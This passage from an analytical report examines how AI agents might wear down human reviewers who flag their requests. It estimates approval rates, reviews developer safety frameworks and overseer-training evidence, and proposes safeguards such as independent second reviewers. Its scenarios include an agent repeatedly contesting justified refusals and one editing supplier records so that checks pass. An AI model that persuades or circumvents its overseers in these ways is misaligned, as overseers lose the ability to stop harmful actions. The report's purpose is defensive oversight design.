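Now suppose that the agent contests every flag and the reviewer sometimes yields:

*bad requests approved = 2 missed + (18 flagged × share of flags on which the reviewer yields)*

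Students in the drone-strike simulation reversed 58.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed. If the reviewer yields at that rate, about 10.5 of the 18 flagged requests go through, even though the agent has hidden nothing. Together with the 2 the reviewer missed, about 12.5 bad requests go through, so a reviewer who spotted 90% of them stops fewer than 40%.

The borrowed rate may well be too high. The students were unsure of their first answers and could not look again, whereas a reviewer can reopen the request and check the account number. Many of the students' first answers were also wrong, while all 18 of these flags are right, and people tend to keep judgements they can support. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up correct judgements far less often than the students did, though their rate is not directly comparable. Reviewers might also soon stop trusting an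 agent that objected to every flag.

The rate could also be too low. The robot said little more than that it disagreed, whereas a current model can produce a page of reasons in a second and can object more than once. The table compares an agent that objects once with one that objects up to three times, assuming the reviewer is equally likely to yield each time.

| Chance of yielding to each objection | Bad requests approved after one objection | After up to three objections |
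|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 25% | 6.5 | 12.4 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 17.8 |
| 58.3% | 12.5 | 18.7 |

A reviewer who gives in to only a quarter of objections does about as badly after three rounds as one who gives in at the students' rate does after one. This calculation overstates the effect of persistence, because a reviewer who has refused twice is probably more stubborn than average. But the consultants' experience with GPT-4 suggests that an AI could realistically object repeatedly, and a tired reviewer may give in more easily.

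Reviewers who never yield would stop every bad request they flag, but they would also block the good requests they flag by mistake. Suppose the reviewer in this example wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 requests, or 49. The agent is then right in 49 of the 67 cases where it objects, or 73%. A reviewer who never yields blocks all 49, and the company loses much of the benefit of having an agent that can explain itself. A reviewer who yields to 58.3% of the objections regardless of their merit approves about 29 of the good requests, but also the 10.5 bad ones.

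The best reviewer would distinguish justified objections from unjustified ones. Yielding to 90% of the justified objections and 10% of the unjustified ones would leave about 5 good requests blocked and let about 4 bad ones through. The overall rate of yielding is therefore a poor measure of how good a reviewer is. For irreversible actions, such as wiping a hospital's records, never yielding may still be the right policy, because a few dozen needless delays do less harm than one mistaken approval.

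### What developers test for

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they look for in new models and describe what they will do if they find them. Google and OpenAI treat manipulation quite differently, and neither has a threshold that specifically covers a model persuading its own overseers.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and Google kept it in version 3.1 (April 2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to extra harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

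Google's framework classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model. For misuse, Google requires a review of safeguards before it releases a model outside the company, but not before staff use the model internally. Yet some of the most important overseers are the developer's own employees, who work with new models first. A separate threshold does cover internal use, for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. Google defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms. Talking a reviewer into an approval could arguably count, but the definition does not mention persuasion.

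Google also tests for manipulation with human participants. The results it released with Gemini 3 came from Akbulut and colleagues' method, and Google DeepMind (2026) says that measuring both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds helps the company design safeguards. But the effects varied by topic and by country, particularly between India and the other two countries. If results for supplements do not carry over to investments, they are unlikely to show how a security engineer would respond to an agent asking for wider access.

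The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

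OpenAI did not say in its announcement which criterion persuasion fails. The last one is a reasonable guess for mass persuasion, because opinions shift slowly and often shift back. But that explanation doesn't fit persuading an overseer well, because a single approval can take effect immediately and be irreversible. Some outside critics objected to the change. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

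Legal requirements have since brought the subject back in a weaker form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, includes harmful manipulation among four categories of risk. It describes three levels of severity, with examples, for each of the other categories but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it. Its definition mentions influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Monitoring makes sense for those because OpenAI can look for coordinated accounts, but it is less suited to a single conversation in which a model convinces one person who has the power to approve something. The framework's category for loss of control, which includes deception and evading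 a developer's controls, comes closer to covering that case.

The new document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said at the time "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. Two events prompted the rewrite, and both concerned hacking. One unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during testing, and OpenAI thought that another model might have reached its critical level of cyber ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, still applies the framework and links to the April 2025 version, which does not track persuasion.

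The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, deals with overseers more directly than either framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that under the version current in November 2026, models should be honest and support human agency. They must also actively support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and raise any disagreement openly. A model that followed these rules would not wear down a reviewer over a justified flag. However, only testing can show how often OpenAI's models follow them when a reviewer is keeping them from finishing a task.

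## Training overseers to resist undue influence

A company can't count on every model to accept a justified refusal, so it might also train the people who review the model's work. Few trials have tested such training on people whose job is to oversee AI. The closest evidence comes from ordinary chatbot users, military cadets, and office workers sent simulated phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to get people to click a harmful link. Most of these trials measure how often people resist bad influence, which doesn't by itself show whether their judgement has improved.

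### Better judgement or more suspicion

An overseer who refuses everything never accepts bad advice, but is no use to anyone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test must measure how well people catch AI errors together with how well they leave correct output alone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a real signal from noise, combines the two in one number:

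*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

H is the share of good advice that a person accepts, and F is the share of bad advice they accept. The function z converts a proportion to a standard normal score, its position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The difference, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the person tells good advice from bad, and it is zero for someone who accepts both equally often.

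Suppose that a reviewer accepts 90% of good advice and 60% of bad advice before a training course, and 75% and 36% afterwards:

*before: 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03*

*after: 0.67 − (−0.36) = 1.03*

The reviewer accepts much less bad advice, but only because the course has made them less willing to accept any advice. They are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the course had improved their judgement, they might have accepted 36% of bad advice and still accepted 90% of good advice. The table shows what each outcome would mean for 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are bad.

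| Reviewer | d′ | Bad advice accepted | Good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.03 | 60 | 90 |
| More suspicious after training | 1.03 | 36 | 225 |
| Better judgement after training | 1.64 | 36 | 90 |

Suspicion can still be worthwhile. Here it stops 24 more bad recommendations but also blocks 135 more good ones, which is worth it if a bad approval does more than about six times as much harm as a needless refusal. But a manager could probably get the same result without paying for a course, by telling reviewers to refuse more often.

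The measure also applies when an agent contests a reviewer's flags. A reviewer who yields to 90% of justified objections and 10% of unjustified ones has a d′ of 2.56, while one who yields to 58.3% of both has a d′ of 0. The formula assumes that good and bad advice seem equally variable to the reviewer, so a small difference in d′ between two people means little.

### Warnings

Telling people that a machine can be wrong does not seem to be enough. The robot in the drone-strike simulation said that it could make mistakes, and students still reversed most of the answers it disagreed with. The physicians whom ChatGPT misled had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Neither study had a comparison group that went without the warning or the course, so these may have helped a little.

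Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them has worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who each discussed a political question with a chatbot that was trying to change their mind. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences saying that language models can make honest mistakes, but can also be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side of an issue.

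The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. The reduction was 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment, where GPT-4.1 argued about housing. It was 3.2 points in the second, where Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political topics, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. Also telling some people in the second experiment which side the chatbot would argue for gave no detectable extra protection.

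The true protection may be somewhat larger than 48%. The chatbot usually argued against a person's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. So some of the change in the unwarned group was probably not persuasion, and a warning could not have prevented it. But people who have just read that a chatbot may manipulate them might be reluctant to admit that it changed their mind, which would make the warning look more effective than it was.

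Orchinik and Rand found that the warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, and concluded that it protected people specifically against political persuasion. This doesn't follow, because stated trust often fails to predict whether people take a machine's advice. All the chatbots in the experiments had a hidden agenda, so the results can't show whether warned people would also have resisted an honest chatbot with a good argument. The researchers say future work should test the warning on beneficial persuasion.

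The protection did not differ detectably between political topics, but the researchers tested people immediately after the warning. An overseer would see the same short warning every working day and might soon stop reading it.

Military cadets may be better than the general public at judging AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public, but were about as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice. This is the pattern good training should produce. But the study compared two populations and did not test a course, and cadets differ from the public in age, education and much else. Both groups also rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, so a course that only warned them about automation bias would have addressed the less common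 of their two errors.

### Experience of the system's failures

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, a 2026 paper on AI literacy, argues that people need to experience AI's failures for themselves, because being told about them is not enough. The paper offers more theory than testing to support this claim, and the robot experiments give it mixed support. Seeing a robot get lost discouraged many people from following it in the virtual fires, but not in the real building.

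Those experiments didn't train the participants, who saw one failure with no explanation of its cause and no chance to practise. A single unexplained failure gives people a reason to abandon a machine altogether, but it doesn't teach them when the machine is likely to be right. A reviewer who knows that an agent misreads scanned invoices but handles typed ones well can refuse the scanned ones and approve the typed ones, which raises d′.

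Showing overseers only correct suggestions at first may instead do harm. The radiologists in the mammogram study, for example, began with a run of correct suggestions meant to build their trust. A supplier who demonstrates a product only on cases it handles well gives new users a similar introduction.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 274 American adults. About half watched a video on the history of AI. The others played the part of a language model in training, to experience how a model comes to produce biased or persuasive text. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated sample answers, and then chose the replies that would earn the higher reward. During the exercise, they also saw examples of manipulation, wrote persuasive messages about losing weight, and saw how a model uses emotional appeals.

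Everyone then dealt with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no stated cause, and the third helped book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". The odds of giving in to the agent were 42% lower among those who had played the model than in the video group. If half of the video group had given in, for example, about 37% of the other group would have done so. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%, so the estimate is very uncertain.

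These results show some sign of transfer, since the success rate also fell for the hotel agent, whose "Featured" label was subtler than an open appeal. However, each group had only about 45 people per agent, too few to say much about any single agent. People met the agent in the same session as the training, so the trial doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

The training also made people less likely to give to the charity, which looks like general suspicion. Fan and colleagues see a sign of discernment in the amounts given. Among those who paid, the trained group gave more to the charity than the video group did (an average of $71.81, compared with $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18, compared with $60.82). But the training affected who paid, so the people who paid in the two groups may not have been alike. There is also no correct amount to give to charity, and a test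 for overseers would need requests with right answers.

### Inoculation

Inoculation means exposing people to a weakened form of a manipulative tactic so that they can resist the full-strength version later. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. For example, a person might read a weak argument against one of their beliefs, along with a rebuttal, to practise defending that belief before they meet a stronger argument.

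*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* describes a 2010 review by Banas and Rains, which pooled many studies and found that inoculation had robust effects in a variety of contexts. Resistance even extended to arguments that the inoculation had not covered, an effect called "umbrella protection". This would matter a great deal to overseers, because nobody can list in advance every argument that a capable model might use. But the arguments in a persuasion study do not change in response to the person's defences, whereas a model can detect that a reviewer has learned to distrust urgency and switch to another tactic.

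In a field experiment on YouTube, researchers showed about 5.4 million users 90-second videos in the advertising slot. The videos contained weakened examples of manipulation techniques such as emotional language, scapegoating and false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. The experiment shows that inoculation can reach millions of people cheaply. But recognising scapegoating in a video is very different from refusing a request at work that mixes the tactic with true and relevant information.

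Inoculation may also prepare people for the wrong tactics. In experiments, manipulative techniques did not reliably make an AI more influential, while making a large number of factual claims did seem to. Overseers trained to spot guilt-tripping, flattery and false urgency would therefore be well prepared for tactics that may not have swayed them much anyway, but less prepared for a large number of plausible claims.

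A course could treat giving a page of reasons as a persuasion tactic in its own right. Trainees could reject a bad request, receive 12 arguments in its favour, and practise finding the one claim that would settle the matter. GPT-4's replies to the consultants who questioned it would be good material for this exercise.

### Simulated attacks

Companies have far more experience with phishing exercises than with any other training against manipulation. The usual method is to send staff a fake phishing email and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks the link. In trials with thousands of participants who did not know that a test was coming, this method has had small effects.

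*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an unusually careful test of the method. More than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, received simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message when they clicked.

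The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Which email people received mattered much more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31.0% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Training barely helped against the vacation email, and 30% to 32% of each trained group still clicked on it.

These figures are better evidence about the programme than about how training affects people who pay attention to it, because only people who clicked saw a training page, and most of them ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received one and did not finish it, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway. Those who finished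 several static pages were more likely to click later, perhaps because only people who keep clicking get several chances to finish a page.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) avoided the attention problem by studying mandatory courses. Rozema and Davis assigned 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm to a video lecture with a quiz, the same lecture with interactive exercises, or no training. Each person received one simulated phishing email within three months. Neither course had a significant effect on how often people clicked on or reported the email. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy-to-spot emails and 15.0% of the hard-to-spot ones.

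The title slightly overstates how certain the result is. The untrained group had only 462 people, because the firm required nearly everyone to take the course on time. This makes the margin of error almost 3 points, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of the size found in San Diego. The two results are consistent, and both rule out the large benefits a company might hope for.

Training can also backfire. In an earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the participants saw a training page after clicking on a phishing email. Over 15 months, 801 people in that half clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), describes overconfidence as a possible effect of such training. According to Ho and colleagues, the follow-up found that training reduced clicks slightly,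 but no more than an email that only warned of consequences for failing future tests. The benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

People also seem to forget what they learn from these exercises. Ho and colleagues found no relationship between how recently someone had taken the annual security course and how often they clicked on phishing links. They cite earlier studies in which scores on security quizzes returned to their old level after four to five months, and one in which the gains from a single session were gone after a month.

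*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether lessons from one phishing email carry over to the next. It analysed 17 phishing exercises that a university ran with 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email had a 20.0% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. Much of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After allowing for those differences, the paper estimates that a click and the lesson that followed it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase was larger when the next email used similar persuasive cues, even though a lesson about those cues should have helped most in that case.

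The lesson's design also seemed to matter. Pages that discussed emotions and mental shortcuts, or that explained how to report a suspicious message, largely removed the tendency to click again, while pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. However, each page belonged to one email, so with only 17 pairs, the page's effect is hard to separate from the email's. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so there is also no way to tell from this study what would have happened without one.

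A low click rate has the same weakness as a low rate of accepting bad advice, because someone who stops clicking links altogether will pass every exercise but also miss genuine emails, such as one about their pension. To calculate d′, these trials would also have had to record how staff treated real messages.

Overseers might learn more from such exercises than office staff do, because checking requests is an overseer's job, whereas for a nurse opening an email, security is a distraction from patients. But an AI agent can respond to a refusal with a better argument, which most phishing emails can't do, and an overseer can't avoid the agent's messages the way a cautious employee can avoid links.

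### A programme the evidence would support

A sensible programme would begin with a set of realistic requests, some good and some with planted errors, and an AI agent that defends all of them. The trainee decides whether to approve each request, hears the agent's case and then decides again. Recording both decisions separates trainees who missed an error from those who spotted it and were talked out of it. The agent must sometimes be right when it objects to a refusal, or trainees will learn that the safe answer is always to refuse.

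Trainees should get feedback right after each final decision, on good requests they refused as well as bad ones they approved. The feedback should include what to do next time, such as which record to open or whom to call. The phishing results suggest that this helps more than pointing out clues in a message the trainee will never see again. The exercises should be part of paid work, since people ignore lessons that interrupt something else.

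The test should use tactics that the practice sessions left out. If trainees have practised against flattery and false deadlines, for example, the agent in the test could bury a bad request in accurate but irrelevant detail, or claim that the trainee approved the same thing last week. A good score would then be evidence that the trainees had learned to check requests, and had not just memorised a list of tricks.

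A comparison group should handle the same requests without feedback, because people may improve with practice alone. Trainers should repeat the test after a month and again after about five months, by which time the gains in earlier studies had disappeared. If the trained group's d′ has fallen to the comparison group's level, the trained overseers need a refresher or a different course.

One trainee's score will be imprecise. With 50 good and 50 bad requests, the margin of error on d′ is between 0.5 and 0.6, about as large as the improvement from 1.03 to 1.64 in the earlier example. A company can judge the course by averaging over many trainees, but it should be slow to certify or dismiss anyone based on a single session. The formula also can't produce a usable score if someone accepts none of the bad requests, because the z-score of zero is infinite, so testers need to include enough difficult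 cases to avoid perfect scores.

Classroom results may not carry over to the job. Trainees expect trouble when half of the requests are bad, but in ordinary work they might see hundreds of good requests between bad ones. Some of the repeat tests should therefore be harmless requests planted in the normal queue, as in a phishing exercise. The parts of this programme come from trials on different people and tasks, and the combination has not been tested.

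### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI embedded in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as biometric identification. *Article 14* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the company that supplies such a system to enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

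The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters as well as training, because even a well-trained reviewer can do little about a suspicious payment if they aren't allowed to delay it.

Neither duty applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

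A duty on AI literacy that is not limited to high-risk systems has applied since February 2025, but the same amendment weakened it. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that the law sets no standard training and does not require companies to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

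Many of the overseers most exposed to a persuasive agent may fall outside the stricter rules, because an agent that merges code or pays invoices is not obviously a high-risk system under the Act. Even where the rules apply, awareness of automation bias is a weak standard. The pilots who shut down an engine on a false alert had insisted that they would never do so, and a lecture on automation bias might well not have changed their minds. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess whether human oversight is effective. Regulators could ask for overseers' H and F on planted requests, which would show whether overseers can act on what they have been told.

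## Shielding overseers through the design of their work

Training relies on overseers to notice bad influence every time it appears. A company can instead change what they see, when they see it and who else has to agree. Some evidence from medicine supports this approach. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which measures at the moment of decision, such as checklists and pauses, improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias did.

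### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept a machine's answer. In one form, overseers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This targets compliance that comes from believing the machine is accurate, because people who have already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

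When the AI was wrong, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time under the three forcing designs. In these cases, the designs raised the share of people who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but 49% of people with no AI picked it. Across all cases, accuracy was about the same with the designs (57%) as without them (56%).

Judging by these averages, the designs also made people use correct advice slightly less often, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. People's ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by d′, rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so the designs did more than make them suspicious, but they were still far from reliable. None of the three designs worked significantly better than the others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, also found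 that most differences in over-reliance between designs were not significant.

A study of invented criminal cases shows more clearly that an AI's wrong assessment can change a judgement someone has already made. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last of three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But once the first group had seen the assessment and could revise their answers, only 43% were right, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen it from the start. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had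 the same result.

Only 10 of the 74 people in the first group adopted the AI's verdict, while 32 settled on "medium". The wrong advice had mostly left them unsure, so a company needs a rule for such cases. The safe rule is to hold a risky request until someone else has looked at it.

However, reviewers may not admit to being unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy helped only modestly.

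The participants in the drone-strike simulation had also committed to an answer first, yet they usually reversed it when the robot disagreed. In the first experiment, people who reversed their answer were no more confident in the new one than in the old, so many seem to have given way without being convinced. Holbrook and colleagues suggest two other kinds of cognitive forcing for such decisions: giving people time to deliberate before the advice arrives, and giving advice only on request.

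A recorded first judgement may therefore help the company more than the reviewer, because it shows when the reviewer has changed their mind. The company can then ask which new fact justified the change, or send the case to another person. A company worried about persuasion should add this extra step when a reviewer drops a refusal. In Catalonia, the extra step instead applies when officials disagree with RisCanvi, a system they use to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues report that a second person must validate any change an official makes to the system's estimate, and that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. The validation may not be the reason they disagree so rarely, but it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

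Recording a judgement takes time, and hurried reviewers may enter anything to get to the next screen. People may also resist the designs that help them most. In the meal experiment, people who liked and trusted a design less tended to do better when the advice was wrong. The benefits were also larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

### Taking away the human manner

A company can remove an agent's name, voice, displayed emotions and use of the word "I". People are then less likely to comply just to avoid feeling rude or unkind, but the change doesn't reduce their belief that the machine is accurate. The gain may be small. In the drone simulation, people gave way to a machine with a text box only 2.8 percentage points less often than to a talking humanoid. With that difference, a reviewer who has correctly flagged 18 bad requests would stop about half a request more on average.

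A machine-like style could even increase deference. In Sidney Scott-Sharoni's experiment on moral questions, people liked a human-like agent better but followed a robotic one more. *Putting a human in the loop* found that people followed an algorithm's recommendations more closely than another person's, even though the recommendations were almost always identical. When participants had to hand over a decision completely, 66% chose the algorithm, despite knowing that both were equally accurate. This study is only indirect evidence about removing human-like cues, because it compared a machine with a human rather than two styles of machine.

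The effect of making a machine plainer probably depends on the task. Some military cadets in a study by Tossell and colleagues doubted that a program could understand right and wrong, and a plainer machine might raise more such doubts. A reviewer checking account numbers has no similar reason to distrust a machine.

The wording of a disclaimer matters too. Babel and colleagues want most systems to give reminders such as "Remember, I am just a robot but my calculations recommend…". This wording discourages people from treating the robot as a person, but the phrase "my calculations recommend" also encourages them to trust its calculations.

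Removing "I" would also remove first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which these made people rely less on a language model's answers. An impersonal confidence score may not be an adequate substitute. In the meal experiment, people who saw a message giving the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was uncertain did not do significantly better than people who saw only its explanation. A rule against first-person speech should therefore exempt admissions of doubt.

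Displayed emotion is the best cue to remove from an AI system. A robot's plea had a large effect on whether people switched it off. A reviewer deciding on an invoice learns nothing useful from an agent's distress. Even without such displays, people will anthropomorphise plain software to some extent, and Babel and colleagues point out that any system has to communicate in ways humans understand.

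### Shorter, slower and later

An AI can make claims faster than anyone can check them, and limits on the length and speed of its messages address this problem. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write short messages at a human pace, it was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters, but it was still as persuasive. Those debaters included world champions, so overseers would still face a very good persuader even with these limits.

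A limit on each message also doesn't limit the number of messages. The slower AI exchanged almost as many messages with people as the normal one (an average of 6.4 turns versus 6.5). A company would therefore need to cap that number too, perhaps at one objection per refusal.

Deliberate delays take up a lot of reviewers' time. At 92 seconds per reply, an exchange of 6.4 replies takes about ten minutes. If the reviewer in the contested-flags example had one for each of 67 flags, the waiting alone would take 11 hours. The delay also may not have contributed anything, since the experiment changed length and speed together, and people found the slower AI more human-like. A word limit takes less time and is easier to justify. Its main risk is that an agent limited to 50 words may leave out a qualification the reviewer needs.

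A cooling-off period delays the decision. It should help most against false urgency and emotional appeals, and it gives the reviewer time to phone someone. The closest test is the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, but that wait came before the advice, so it gave people time to form their own view rather than to recover from an argument they had already read.

A short wait is unlikely to remove much of an argument's effect. In the debating study, the AI's effect on opinions had mostly faded when researchers checked months later, but if it faded at a constant rate, only about 1% of it would disappear in a day. The effect may fade faster at first, but a cooling-off period will still do more good if the reviewer spends it checking the argument. The agent should not be able to send more arguments during that time. Delaying a routine purchase by a day may do no harm, but a company could lose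 its data if a response to a cyberattack is delayed that long.

### Rules and facts from outside the conversation

A company can set its approval criteria before the agent makes its case. For example, it might refuse any payment to a new bank account until someone has called the supplier on a number already on file. A reviewer who follows this rule does not have to judge the agent's explanation for the new account, however moving or well argued it is.

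Evidence for checklists in medicine supports the general idea, but doctors use them to catch their own oversights, not to resist an opponent who has read the list. An agent that learns the criteria can write requests that meet their wording but not their purpose. It can also argue that its case is an exception, which gives it another chance to persuade the reviewer. So the reviewer who handles a request should not be able to exempt it from the criteria. Rules written in advance will then sometimes block a sensible action that nobody foresaw.

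Reviewers also need facts that do not come from the agent. *Is That Clear?* describes research in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, both right and wrong. An independent source, such as the bank's own record of an account holder, helps the reviewer tell which recommendations are right.

But people often ignore facts that are in front of them. Participants in the meal experiment could see the plate, and those in the criminal cases had read the witness statements, yet wrong advice misled many of them. The screen should therefore show the account number on the invoice beside the number on file and highlight any mismatch, rather than just link to the records. *Is That Clear?* also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking is more worthwhile, so a company could reward reviewers for errors they find.

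This safeguard fails if the agent can edit the records. An agent that manages the supplier database could change a supplier's account number before requesting the payment, and the screen would show a match. The company would have to prevent the agent from editing the records used for checking, which would remove some of the convenience of having an agent.

### Rotating the reviewers

Someone who reviews the same agent's work every day may grow attached to the agent or feel they owe it some goodwill. Rotating reviewers prevents a long relationship from forming. It also limits how much the agent can learn about what convinces a particular person, but only if the company keeps the agent from storing notes on its reviewers and recognising them when they return.

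The evidence for rotation is indirect. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, people were more likely to say goodbye to their AI after a month than after one session, even when the AI was cold and formal. Giving an AI a plain manner may therefore not remove the need for rotation. However, the relationship-seeking style barely raised people's reliance on the AI, and nobody in the trial had to approve the AI's work.

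Rotation has a serious drawback, because it moves reviewers away after they have learned where an agent tends to go wrong. After three months with an agent, a reviewer may recognise the vague wording it uses when a document is missing. A newcomer has to learn this from scratch unless earlier reviewers have written it down. Rotating every few months would keep more of this knowledge than rotating every day, but no study shows which interval works best.

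### A second reviewer who has not read the argument

Agudo and colleagues conclude that a third party should settle disagreements between a person and an AI. A second reviewer can do this best if they haven't read what the AI told the first reviewer. This protects the final decision from persuasion, pleas and flattery, because the person making it never sees them.

In the contested-flags example, the agent objected to every refusal, and about 12.5 of 20 bad requests got through. Suppose that a second reviewer now checks everything the first has approved, seeing each request but not the conversation. If this person catches 90% of the bad requests independently, about 1.25 get through:

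*12.5 × 0.10 = 1.25*

But the first reviewer missed 2 of the 12.5 without any persuasion, perhaps because the forged invoices were very convincing. A second reviewer with the same training may well miss the same 2:

*2 + (10.5 × 0.10) = 3.05*

This shared blind spot more than doubles the number of bad requests that get through. Adding more people with the same blind spot would not solve the problem. A third reviewer would reduce the total to about 2.1, compared with about 0.1 if all three made independent mistakes. The second reviewer should therefore differ from the first in ways that affect what they notice. When checking the same order, for instance, an accountant and a warehouse manager would look for different faults. The two reviewers should also use different records, because two people who consult the same falsified database will make the same mistake.

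In the arrangement in the table's second row, both reviewers deal with the agent, and each yields to it 58.3% of the time.

| Second reviewer | Requests to read | Bad requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.5 |
| Checks all approvals and also argues with the agent | 972 | 7.8 |
| Checks all approvals without the conversation, but misses the same 2 | 972 | 3.05 |
| Checks all approvals without the conversation, with independent errors | 972 | 1.25 |
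| Checks only the flags that the first reviewer dropped, without the conversation | 39 | 3.05 |

A second reviewer who checks everything would read 972 requests and, with the same 5% false-alarm rate as the first, would wrongly stop about 48 good ones. Checking only the dropped flags means reading 39 requests, and it stops as many bad ones as a full check by a reviewer who shares the first reviewer's blind spot. It can't catch the 2 bad requests that nobody flagged, and it requires a record of the first reviewer's original judgements.

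The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is as careful as someone working alone, but two people who know about each other may both be less careful. The agent usually writes the request too, so it could move its best arguments there. A form with fixed fields, such as the amount, recipient and purpose, would leave it less room to argue.

### Limits built into the system

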